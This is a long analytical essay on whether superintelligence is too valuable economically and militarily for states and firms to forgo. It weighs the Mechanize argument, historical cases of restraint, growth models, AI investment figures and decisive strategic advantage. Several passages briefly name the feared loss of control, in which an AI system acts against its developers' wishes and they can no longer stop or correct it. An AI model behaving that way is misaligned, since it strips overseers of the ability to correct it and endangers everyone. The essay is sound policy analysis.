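# Whether the Economic and Military Value of Superintelligence Makes It Uniquely Hard to Forgo

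## The claim that superintelligence is too valuable to give up, and how to test it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about when anyone could build it, whether anyone could control it, and whether the world could decide to do without it. Some people argue that the world could not, because no technology that states or firms have ever renounced promised as much wealth or power. That argument is partly about AI, but it depends largely on what governments and companies did in the past when they could obtain a valuable technology and had some reason to fear it.

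### Forgoing and pausing

Forgoing a technology means deciding not to build it, with no date set for building it later. A pause is a delay that is meant to end. Both are forms of restraint, which includes any decision to renounce, limit or delay a technology that an actor could have pursued.

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders's office announced a bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI only until a federal regulator has written safety rules (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Fortune reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress (*It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'*, 2026). The bill defines superintelligence unusually widely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic paper, reserves the term for AI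 that greatly exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant domains. Under the bill, a system would qualify if it could match human performance across a broad range of tasks, according to the Senate office's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The permanent ban would therefore cover a good deal of AI that most researchers would not call superintelligent.

Other proposals fall between forgoing superintelligence and pausing its development. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, a statement published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. The statement sets no end date, so the prohibition would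 be a pause only if those conditions can be met. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is closer to a plain pause, though a long one, and warns that even five years might not be enough. It also explains that a pause gets harder to maintain over time because, on past trends, the computation needed to train an AI to a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. After five years, a developer would need roughly 1/243 of the original amount, which far more developers could afford.

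A moratorium's initial label is not a very good guide to how it ends. Biologists who stopped some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 resumed them once they had agreed on safety rules. Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 became a complete exit from nuclear power.

### The argument from Mechanize

The clearest source for the claim is *The future of AI is already written*, an essay by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who argue that society cannot choose AI tools that assist workers over AI agents that replace them. The three want full automation to come sooner. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, and they end the essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Their interest in automation is a reason to read the essay carefully, but it doesn't make the argument false.

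Barnett and colleagues begin by arguing that physics and economic incentives determine the order of invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, working on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, tax bureaucracies and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which people can delay with barriers but not stop.

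Examples like these show, at most, that inventions tend to arrive soon after their ingredients do. They show little about whether people can refuse an invention they see coming. On that question, the essay makes a narrower argument about substitutes, meaning other technologies that give the same actor most of the same benefit. It argues that governments could hold back nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams generate electricity at a similar price. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to stop the spread. Barnett and colleagues conclude that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".

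They rely on the word "quick" to deal with human cloning. They accept that cloning looks like a counterexample, since it is feasible and the world has left it alone. But they argue that a country that cloned people would wait many decades, perhaps centuries, for any competitive benefit, and that only about one generation has passed since cloning became feasible.

Barnett and colleagues also concede that delay and regulation may be possible, but they write that forgoing such a technology entirely is beyond human capabilities. People who repeat the argument tend to leave out this concession, which means that a ten-year pause on superintelligence would not be evidence against it. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technological determinist, starts from the same concession. It accepts that water runs downhill, but points out that some of it stays frozen for a million years and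 that the Amish still exist. It also argues that the route matters even when the destination is fixed. The United States, Canada and India were all going to leave the British Empire, but the American break was rapid, the Canadian one was slow and orderly, and India's came with millions displaced and hundreds of thousands dead. This argument does not affect the claim that superintelligence cannot be forgone entirely, but it weakens the practical conclusion Barnett and colleagues draw, that people may as well speed things up.

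Barnett and colleagues write about automating every job and never mention superintelligence. Their argument doesn't automatically extend to AI that far surpasses human workers, because a country that already had AI able to do every human job would hold something close to a substitute for superintelligence. The essay compares a cleaner using a vacuum cleaner with a thousand robots cleaning a thousand rooms, which explains why agents beat tools but not why the owner of the robots must go on to build something cleverer than any human. The likeliest reason is that a rival might do it first and gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else, including nuclear powers. People who apply the argument to superintelligence therefore probably have to rely more on military competition than Barnett and colleagues do.

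Set out as premises, the extended argument runs as follows.

1. The payoff that states and firms expect from superintelligence exceeds what anyone expected from any technology that was within reach and then renounced.
2. States and firms act on expected payoff, meaning what they think a technology would bring, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is.
3. Fear of harm has never outweighed a payoff of this kind.
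4. So states and firms will not forgo superintelligence.

Strictly speaking, an expected payoff already includes the bad outcomes. The first premise is therefore best read as a claim about the size of the gains, and the premise about fear as a claim that the losses have never been large enough to outweigh the gains.

The premise that states and firms act on expected payoff leaves out whose payoff counts. A technology can be worth a great deal to the world but little to the company that would have to pay for it, or to a president who leaves office before it works.

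The premise about fear has the least support. Barnett and colleagues offer three more cases in which control failed: Catholic monarchies' censorship of the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and the American campaign against strong encryption in the 1990s. In all three, the authorities feared harm to themselves or their own country, while the people who evaded the rules expected to gain from the technology, not to be harmed by it. People who fear superintelligence mostly fear loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can no longer stop or correct it. That would harm the developers along with everyone else, and none of the three cases involved a comparable danger to the people who evaded the rules.

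### Whether anything could count against the claim

Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply published by the Cosmos Institute, argues that no evidence could refute the thesis. If a technology arrives well before its rivals had any need of it, a defender can say it must not have offered a decisive advantage. If people could have built something and didn't, the defender can say it must not have mattered. In both cases, the defender judges the technology's importance by the outcome that its importance is supposed to explain. Drago, who co-founded the start-up Workshop Labs, also accuses the Mechanize founders of narrowing their claim midway, from technologies in general to those with overwhelming advantages.

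Drago seems to be about half right. Barnett and colleagues do give reasons that an observer could check in advance. Somebody in the 1990s could have predicted that cloned children would take decades to be of use to any government, and could have counted the alternatives to a nuclear power station. So the thesis does rule something out, namely that decision-makers would ever renounce a technology they expected to bring a fast, enormous and irreplaceable advantage. But the essay gives no way to judge whether an advantage is "overwhelming" without already knowing the outcome. It also sets no deadline, so a defender can dismiss any case of successful restraint by saying that the restraint will eventually end.

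The remedy is to use only valuations that people made before the decision, as recorded in the memoranda, budgets and forecasts of the officials, generals, scientists and investors of the time. If they expected the technology to be very valuable and then renounced it, the case counts against the thesis, however unimportant the technology looks now. The deadline problem has a similar answer. If a technology stays unbuilt for longer than its own advocates expected it would take to gain the advantage, "not yet" is no longer a good defense of the thesis.

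This rule also makes the comparison with superintelligence fairer. Every figure for the value of superintelligence is a forecast. If we compared those forecasts with what historians now know about a weapon that disappointed everyone, superintelligence would nearly always look more valuable.

One drawback of the rule is that advance valuations are partisan. A laboratory that wants money inflates them, and an official who has already decided to cancel a programme understates them. It helps to look at what sceptics conceded at the time and how much advocates were prepared to spend. The valuation should also include doubts at the time about feasibility, since a weapon that might win a war is worth much less to a government that thinks it has a one-in-twenty chance of working.

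We also need to establish whether people deciding whether to give up a technology had a substitute at the time, or had grounds to expect one. In one of Drago's own examples, wind and solar power could not compete with fossil fuels when governments began to subsidise them. People who disliked the effects of coal paid for years to make these alternatives good enough. The wish to avoid a technology can therefore lead people to create a substitute for it.

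### Choosing the cases

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, argues that people have held back from promising technologies more often than most of us suppose. In a later comment, Maas put the working list at about 160 candidate cases. The Tokugawa shoguns, for example, banned firearms for 250 years, and English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. A Soviet committee stopped an early national computer network. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust" weapons, and the physicist Edward Teller's design for a ten-gigaton bomb, with some 670,000 times the yield at Hiroshima, was never built.

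By Maas's count, governments undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. This bears directly on the Mechanize argument, because it counts against using nuclear weapons as the standard example of a technology nobody can refuse. It does not refute the argument, however. Some of the governments that turned back could rely on an ally's arsenal as a partial substitute, and the weapons existed regardless. Barnett and colleagues make a claim about humanity as a whole. For the world to forgo superintelligence, every actor able to build it would have to hold back, whereas a single state can forgo a bomb that others have.

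The usual objection to the list is that many of its entries failed for ordinary technical or commercial reasons. An actor who drops a technology because it doesn't work, or because something cheaper does, hasn't resisted any temptation. Maas attributes the early decline of the electric car to buyers coming to see petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but weak batteries seem at least as good an explanation. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous.

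Maas concedes much of this. The reasons for giving up a technology in the Verfassungsblog essay include doubts about viability, cost, redundancy, bureaucratic infighting and diplomatic haggling. Maas finds genuine concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only "a few cases", and says that many of the 160 cases still need much further analysis. The cases are best treated as leads, not used to calculate a success rate.

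Maas also points out an error in the other direction. Historians pay less attention to weapons that were never built, so an honest count of restraint will probably be too low. And when a state does forgo a technology, later observers tend to assume that the technology could never have worked. This is the same habit Drago complains of, here applied to past cases.

Both lists have a deeper fault, which is that they select cases by outcome. Barnett and colleagues mostly collect failures of control and Maas collects successes, so neither list can show why control succeeds in some cases and fails in others. A useful comparison needs both technologies that people built, such as the hydrogen bomb, and technologies that they renounced or limited, such as biological weapons. It should include only cases where the decision-makers thought the technology was feasible and valuable.

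Even a good set of cases would not apply directly to AI. Maas notes that restraint by a single country or institution was easier when development was long and uncertain and produced nothing to sell along the way, when one institution owned the whole effort, or when the public found the technology repellent. Several companies are developing AI, and they sell their intermediate products. Maas is therefore far from optimistic.

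### Five questions for each case

If a technology's economic and military value explains who builds it and who refrains, that value should still explain the outcomes after controlling for the other differences between cases. Five questions cover most of those differences, and each needs to be answered according to what the decision-makers believed at the time.

1. What gain did they expect, how soon, and how confident were they?
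2. Who would capture it?
3. Did a substitute exist, or was one in prospect?
4. What harm did people fear, and on whom would it fall?
5. Could each party check that the others were complying?

Barnett and colleagues' argument depends almost entirely on the expected gain from superintelligence and the lack of a substitute for it. A technology that promised a large gain and had no substitute, but that people still chose not to build, would be strong evidence against it. If every renounced technology turns out to have promised little or had a ready substitute, their argument looks right.

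Capture is the share of a technology's total value that goes to the actor who pays for it and decides whether to pursue it. Low capture, rather than caution, may explain some famous refusals, because the decision-maker would have received little of the technology's large total value. Such a case doesn't show whether fear can outweigh the desire for gain, so it would be a mistake to count it as a success for caution.

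The question about harm has two parts because the second, who would be harmed, may matter more. Governments have often accepted dangers to foreigners, soldiers or people downwind of a test site. A danger to the deciders' own country, or to the deciders themselves, is a different consideration, and it is the kind of danger that people who fear loss of control have in mind.

Verification, or checking compliance, matters because few actors want to give up something valuable alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* examines the common assumption that pausing is against a state's own interest. People who assume this point to competitors such as the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. If rivals could reliably inspect one another, that example would be much less persuasive. Dasdan (2025), in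 *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, compares AI with successful arms control on eight dimensions and finds AI less favourable to coordination on most of them. That should worry anyone who hopes to copy an old treaty. But because the comparison is with agreements that worked, it can't show which of the eight dimensions made them work, or whether one very favourable dimension can make up for several unfavourable ones.

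## The economic payoff that firms and investors expect from superintelligence

The simplest reason to expect a large payoff from AI that could do any job is that most of the world's income is pay for work. World output is about $120 trillion a year. If workers earn between 50% and 70% of that, people are now paid $60 trillion to $84 trillion a year for work that such an AI could do.

Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, has used this reasoning to attract investors. *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to tell them its "total addressable market" exceeded $30 trillion. A total addressable market is the annual revenue a company would earn if it won every possible customer, and Anthropic reportedly based its estimate on all the work that AI models could complete. Fred Hickey, a technology analyst, called the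 figure nonsense because the whole US economy produces only $32.5 trillion a year. Anthropic also sells abroad, so that comparison isn't decisive. But the estimate is a ceiling, and it doesn't show how much of the market Anthropic expects to win.

### How automation could speed up growth

The payoff would be larger still if AI made the economy grow faster. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examine whether it could. The paper supplies much of the economics behind their later claim in the Mechanize essay that automation is irresistible. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. If world output started at $120 trillion, the first such year would add over $36 trillion, more than the United States now produces annually.

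Their simpler model has no research in it at all:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Y is output, L is the number of workers, K is the stock of machines, buildings and other capital, and A is the level of technology, which is held fixed. In today's economy L grows slowly, because firms can't produce workers the way they produce machines. Investment therefore goes into K, where returns diminish. Doubling K alone raises output by only 23%, since 2^0.3 is about 1.23.

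Now suppose that L includes AI workers, which firms can buy. The economy saves a share *s* of its output and spends part of the savings on AI workers, at a cost of *c* dollars each, and the rest on K. Doubling both L and K doubles output. That doubles savings, which in turn doubles the number of AI workers and machines that firms can add the following year. Growth no longer fades. Its speed depends on how much the economy saves and how cheap an AI worker is. Using US figures for the capital stock and labour force, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth exceeds 30% a year if

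c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

The estimate of *c* uses a best guess that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 computer operations a second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. A dollar's worth of AI hardware performs about 2 × 10^18 operations a year, so an AI worker would cost about $15,000. The condition then holds if the economy saves at least a fifth of its output, consistent with past saving rates in Western countries.

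This result depends heavily on the guess about the brain. In the model, growth is proportional to c^−0.7, where c is the cost of an AI worker, so if that cost were $150,000 instead of $15,000, growth would fall from 30% to about 6%, before allowing for wear and tear. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that both kinds of capital lose far less than 30% of their value each year. That is reasonable for buildings, but less so for AI chips, which companies commonly write off over five or six years.

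Erdil and Besiroglu's other model adds research, and here growth accelerates. K stands for everything that firms can buy, including AI workers. Suppose that doubling K raises output by 74% if technology stays the same. Research improves technology, although good ideas get harder to find. The model uses an estimate for the US economy which implies that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. Doubling both K and research effort therefore multiplies output by 1.74 × 1.25, or about 2.17. Since output more than doubles, the economy can fund each doubling in less time than the one before. More generally, if doubling K multiplies output by 2^β, growth accelerates whenever β is above 0.68.

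In the second model, taken literally, output becomes infinite on a particular date. Something outside the model would have to stop this growth, and the dispute is over what would do so and how soon.

### What could slow the growth down

Economists' best-known objection is that the tasks that resist automation come to limit the whole economy, which they call Baumol effects. Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work and AI automates 90 of them. People still have to do the other ten, so output per worker rises tenfold and then stops until those hours are automated too. Erdil and Besiroglu cite work by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which, for this reason, growth can be modest even when automation is nearly complete.

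This is a good objection to explosive growth, but a weaker one to the claim that the economic payoff would be enormous. A tenfold rise in output per worker would be worth far more than any technology that governments or companies have renounced, even if it took decades. People who doubt the payoff need to argue that the unautomated share will stay large, or that AI will be too expensive to replace people in most of the tasks it can do.

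Some inputs, such as land and energy, are also hard to expand quickly, and customers may prefer some goods and services to come from people. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that critics rarely calculate how much growth these limits would still permit. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the limits would permit a lot of growth. They consider regulation a more serious obstacle, but doubt that governments could sustain restrictions worldwide when the incentives to build AI are so strong and the cost of training it is falling. That doubt can't serve as evidence here, because the dispute is about whether governments could sustain such restrictions.

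Erdil and Besiroglu are more cautious in their paper than in their later essay for Mechanize. They give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century, and warn that they are applying growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

### What companies and investors have staked

The sums that people commit are better evidence of what they expect than an investor presentation is. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the company filing cited in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The company made an operating loss of $567 million and disclosed spending commitments of $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Those commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's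 rate. However, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that only $70 billion is due within 12 months.

Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on the first day of trading, according to CBS News in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

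*The AI Boom's Two Engines*, by the economist Jason Furman (2026), puts US spending on data centres and their equipment at roughly $840 billion a year, or about 2.5% of GDP. Seven companies involved in the buildout account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of all US public companies since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. In Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026), Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh expects the buildout to cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. As a share of the economy, that would exceed the American booms in railroads, highways and telecommunications.

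The usual comparison is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and cost about $30 billion in today's money, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025).

| Sum | Amount | Manhattan Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's commitments due within 12 months | $70 billion | 2.3 |
| Money raised in Anthropic's share sale | $81.3 billion | 2.7 |
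| US data-centre spending in one year | $840 billion | 28 |
| All of Anthropic's disclosed commitments | $895.4 billion | 30 |
| Projected buildout, 2025 to 2032 | $10.3 trillion | about 340 |

The ratios are startling but somewhat misleading. The American economy was much smaller in the 1940s, so $30 billion understates the burden of the Manhattan Project. More importantly, the government had nothing to sell before the bomb worked and little to sell afterwards, whereas a data centre can earn money from customers who want help with code or legal documents even if no one builds superintelligence.

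That makes it hard to tell what investors are paying for. Nolan interviewed Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist, about the $30 trillion figure. Brunicki expects professional investors to ignore it and forecast about five years of revenue from Anthropic's contracts and near-term products. Anthropic reportedly aims for close to $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade. A value of $1.5 trillion would be about seven and a half times those sales, which is high, but investors could justify it without expecting superintelligence.

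A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. If investors were sure that Anthropic would win a tenth of a $30 trillion market, they would expect annual revenue of $3 trillion. At its recent adjusted operating margin of 15%, the company would earn $450 billion a year, and at 20 times earnings it would be worth $9 trillion. Investors valued it at a sixth of that. They may have thought success was unlikely or distant, or expected competition to reduce profits, but the valuation alone isn't enough to tell which.

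In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. He also concludes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. If he is right, investors who want only a profitable software company are also financing an attempt to build much more capable AI.

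### Who would keep the gains

A technology could transform the world economy while making its developers only moderately rich. The $30 trillion estimate values AI's work at roughly what people now charge for it. But if an AI worker costs $15,000 to provide and several companies sell equivalent ones, competition will soon push the price down from a lawyer's salary towards that cost, and most of the gain will go to customers.

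Early signs suggest that lower prices and payments to suppliers may limit how much AI developers profit from growing demand. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so lower prices offset roughly a tenth of the gain from increased usage. Brunicki expects further pressure from specialised models that companies build on cheap open-source systems. Anthropic's operating expenses for the quarter were $17.5 billion, slightly more than its revenue, and it attributed the loss mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts.

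A company that had superintelligence well before anyone else could keep prices high, or use it to run other businesses instead of renting it out. How much of the value a developer keeps therefore depends on the length of its lead as well as on the technology. A developer that thinks its rivals will catch up within months should expect to keep much less than one that thinks it will stay ahead for years.

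A company that expects to keep little of the value it creates may still be unwilling to stop. An airline may earn thin profits from a new generation of aircraft and still have to buy them, because it would lose customers to rivals if it kept its old planes. Likewise, an AI company may expect to gain little from reaching superintelligence but to lose its whole business if a competitor gets there first. A company driven by this fear of being left behind would lose much less if a rule stopped all the competitors at once than if it stopped alone.

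A government captures more of the total economic value of superintelligence than any company does, because it can tax customers' gains as well as developers' profits. It may also want the technology for its military value.

### A company's gain and everyone else's loss

The gap between private and total value also exists for harm, where it is probably wider. A company worth $1.5 trillion might, for example, try to build superintelligence. Success would create $10 trillion in total value, of which the company would capture $1 trillion. Failure would destroy the company and halve world output for ten years, at a cost of about $600 trillion. These numbers are invented, except for the company's value and the current world output used to calculate the $600 trillion.

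If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, the company's shareholders have a 95% chance of gaining $1 trillion and a 5% chance of losing $1.5 trillion, for an average gain of $875 billion. For the world as a whole, the possibility of success is worth $9.5 trillion on average, and the possibility of catastrophe loses $30 trillion on average. A company that considered only its shareholders would go ahead at any risk below 40%, but the attempt is worthwhile for the world only if the risk is below about 1.6%.

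Legal liability would not close this gap. A 5% risk would deter the company only if it expected to pay about $19 trillion after a catastrophe, and it could not pay a tenth of that. Somebody would have to charge it for the risk beforehand, perhaps through compulsory insurance, or prohibit the attempt.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that Anthropic's prospectus covers catastrophe, lost jobs and rogue AI agents as possible costs to the company, but doesn't estimate what its products might cost everyone else. This omission is not very surprising, because a prospectus exists to warn investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a legal duty that most companies don't have. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of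 the people its conduct affects. That duty might change its decisions, although Chakravorti notes that the company's disclosures about it describe effort rather than results.

The example fits some catastrophes better than others. It assumes that executives and shareholders risk only their shares, which is clearly wrong if an AI kills everyone, because they would die too. An executive who took extinction seriously could refuse out of self-interest.

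Competition weakens even that motive. If the executive believes that a rival will build the same system anyway, with the same 5% risk, refusing does not make anyone safer. The risk is the same either way, so only the $1 trillion affects the decision. Even a company that would bear the entire $600 trillion loss would make the same choice. So a company may go ahead because it thinks stopping would not reduce the danger, even if it has not decided that the prize is worth that danger.

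### Reasons to expect less, or to expect it later

The measured economic benefits of AI are small so far. Furman estimates that the data-centre buildout has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% if the stock-market boom is included. The estimate uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model and assumes that 75% of the extra investment was spent on imports, which add nothing to US GDP. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also find that AI investment contributes less to growth once imports are subtracted.

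These estimates measure the effect of building data centres, not the value of what the data centres do. Furman deliberately leaves out productivity gains from AI, and describes the signs of them so far as "debatable and not large". The Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) examine those gains more directly in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They find that AI's effects on productivity growth still appear small and that most firms use it lightly or not at all. Both results show that investors are paying for benefits that have mostly not arrived, but neither refutes a forecast about AI that can replace workers completely.

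Furman's simulation also estimates that if the boom ended and the stock-market gains vanished, US growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. Furman treats this as one model's estimate, not a definitive answer. Still, it suggests that the immediate economic loss from restraint would be much smaller than the sums invested. The larger loss would be the future growth that people had hoped for.

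Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a reason why that growth might come slowly in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept that advanced AI will be transformative, but expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than the pace of technical progress does. They say many AI chief executives believe instead that superintelligence will remove these obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which also changed the world.

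Delay greatly reduces what a payoff is worth to an investor. At a discount rate of 7% a year, a dollar that arrives in five years is worth 71 cents today, and one that arrives in thirty years is worth 13 cents. Delay also matters to the Mechanize argument, which covers only advantages that come quickly. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about the delay, superintelligence might be partly exempt from that argument, as human cloning is.

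The disagreement depends on whether AI has to work inside existing organisations. A hospital that adopts AI must retrain staff, change its procedures and satisfy regulators. A new company staffed almost entirely by AI would have much less to reorganise and could take customers from slower competitors, though it would still need permits, factories and people willing to trust it. Kapoor and colleagues' view seems strongest for medicine, law and government, and weakest for software and research, which matter most for building better AI.

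### AI short of superintelligence as a substitute

In Erdil and Besiroglu's simpler model, AI workers are only as productive as the average American worker, and growth comes from having a great many of them. Growth can exceed 30% a year even if technology doesn't improve. So the most dramatic economic forecast in this debate is mainly about cheap, human-level AI rather than superintelligence. Erdil and Besiroglu say they are uncertain about the economic value of superhuman abilities.

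If that is right, human-level AI would provide much of the economic benefit expected from superintelligence. Superintelligence would presumably make some discoveries sooner, and others that no number of ordinary researchers could make, and some of these could be extremely valuable. But the economic case for it should count only this additional benefit, and nobody has a good estimate of that. It should leave out most of the trillions that investors associate with replacing labour, because human-level AI would provide them too.

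Stopping short of superintelligence would also leave today's AI businesses in place. AI Frontiers points out that superintelligence is not yet part of any economy, so restricting it would not disrupt existing systems. That makes it less disruptive than closing working power stations, but this advantage depends on how a law defines superintelligence. The Sanders and Casar bill defines it unusually widely and would also prohibit much of the less capable AI that could be used instead.

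Drago hopes for a more modest alternative to full automation, in which AI helps people do their jobs without replacing them. Workers whose jobs are threatened would pay for tools that kept them competitive, and developers could build those tools around the tasks that AI still does badly. Drago warns that this market must develop while ordinary people still have money to spend. The market seems unlikely to be worth as much as full automation, since a tool that needs a person can work only as many hours as the person does. It might last for some time in fields where the remaining human tasks are essential.

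Human-level AI is a better economic substitute for superintelligence, but it may not be a stable stopping point. Companies that could hire millions of AI workers could assign some of them to AI research, which might produce superintelligence within a few years. A limit would then have to restrict how companies used systems they already owned, and inspectors would find that harder to check than the construction of a new data centre. A decision to forgo superintelligence might therefore sacrifice fairly little economic value and still be very hard to enforce.

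## The military advantage that states expect from superintelligence

Human-level AI might be a good economic substitute for superintelligence, but it could be a poor military substitute if a rival had superintelligence. A country benefits from its income even if a rival earns more, but the usefulness of its army depends mainly on how it compares with the army it has to face. A government could therefore be satisfied with the income from human-level AI and still be unwilling to let a rival develop superintelligence.

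### An ordinary lead and a decisive one

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead big enough for complete world domination. An ordinary military lead falls far short of that. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States has much stronger conventional forces. But Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the podcast 80,000 Hours (2026) that American leverage over Russia has real limits, because the Russians can threaten to raise the risk of nuclear war on any issue that matters enough to them.

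The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar point about North Korea in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, it would have needed a powerful ally to survive a determined attack by a great power, but now its own arsenal deters invasion. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

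To gain a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power, a state would therefore have to remove that power's second-strike capability, which is its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

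Even a state that could do this might not get its way. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union did. Winter-Levy says American leaders held back from a preemptive attack partly because they thought the public would not tolerate one and partly because they did not want to be the aggressors in a new war. The United States also had overwhelming technological superiority in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars.

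### From a research lead to a military one

*The Free World Must Prevail*, part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, gives one of the best-known accounts of how superintelligence could produce such an advantage. In this account, AI takes over AI research and rapidly improves until it is superintelligent. The country that controls it then has billions of automated scientists and engineers, some of whom work on weapons and make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Robots take over factory work, the economy grows by tens of percent a year, and the leading country can produce drones and missile interceptors in numbers that no other country can match.

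Aschenbrenner's main historical comparison is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had roughly equal numbers but weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

The comparison explains why Aschenbrenner thinks a fairly short lead would be enough. A century of progress in ten years is ten times the normal speed, so a country two or three years ahead of its rival would have weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced, the same gap as in the Gulf War. But a three-month lead would equal only two and a half years of normal progress, and armies often cope with a gap of that size.

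Aschenbrenner nevertheless considers it plausible that a lead of only months could be decisive. In that time, AI might advance from roughly human level to well above it, and the first superhuman systems might be able to shut down a rival's forces by hacking them. Aschenbrenner also mentions small drone swarms and new biological weapons, but only hacking would require no manufacturing. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre of RAND, a US research organisation, asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers. Mitre said only that such AI might produce a decisive wonder weapon.

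The Gulf War is better evidence of how much a technological lead is worth than of how quickly a country could acquire one. The coalition had spent many years manufacturing its weapons and training people to use them. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm would need factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with one another. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, unlike China and Russia, so its defeat is a poor guide to a war against either of them.

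Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects a similar advantage but focuses more on who gets it. In 2024 he called on a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which could lead to an "eternal 1991". In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI could arrive within one or two years and might be the most serious threat to national security in a century, as Fortune (2026) reported.

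In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if the United States and China were neck and neck, both would have rational grounds to keep developing the technology because it has so much economic and military value, "absent very strong evidence of danger". This is close to the claim that superintelligence is too valuable to forgo, but it allows that fear could outweigh that value, which the stronger version of the argument rules out.

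### Two conditions for a decisive advantage

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) identifies two conditions that superintelligence would have to meet to give its first developer a decisive military advantage. The leap in capability must be so sudden that rivals can't match it, and it must undermine their ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. The paper grants both conditions to people who favour a race, without defending either, and argues that the race would then be extremely dangerous for the states taking part.

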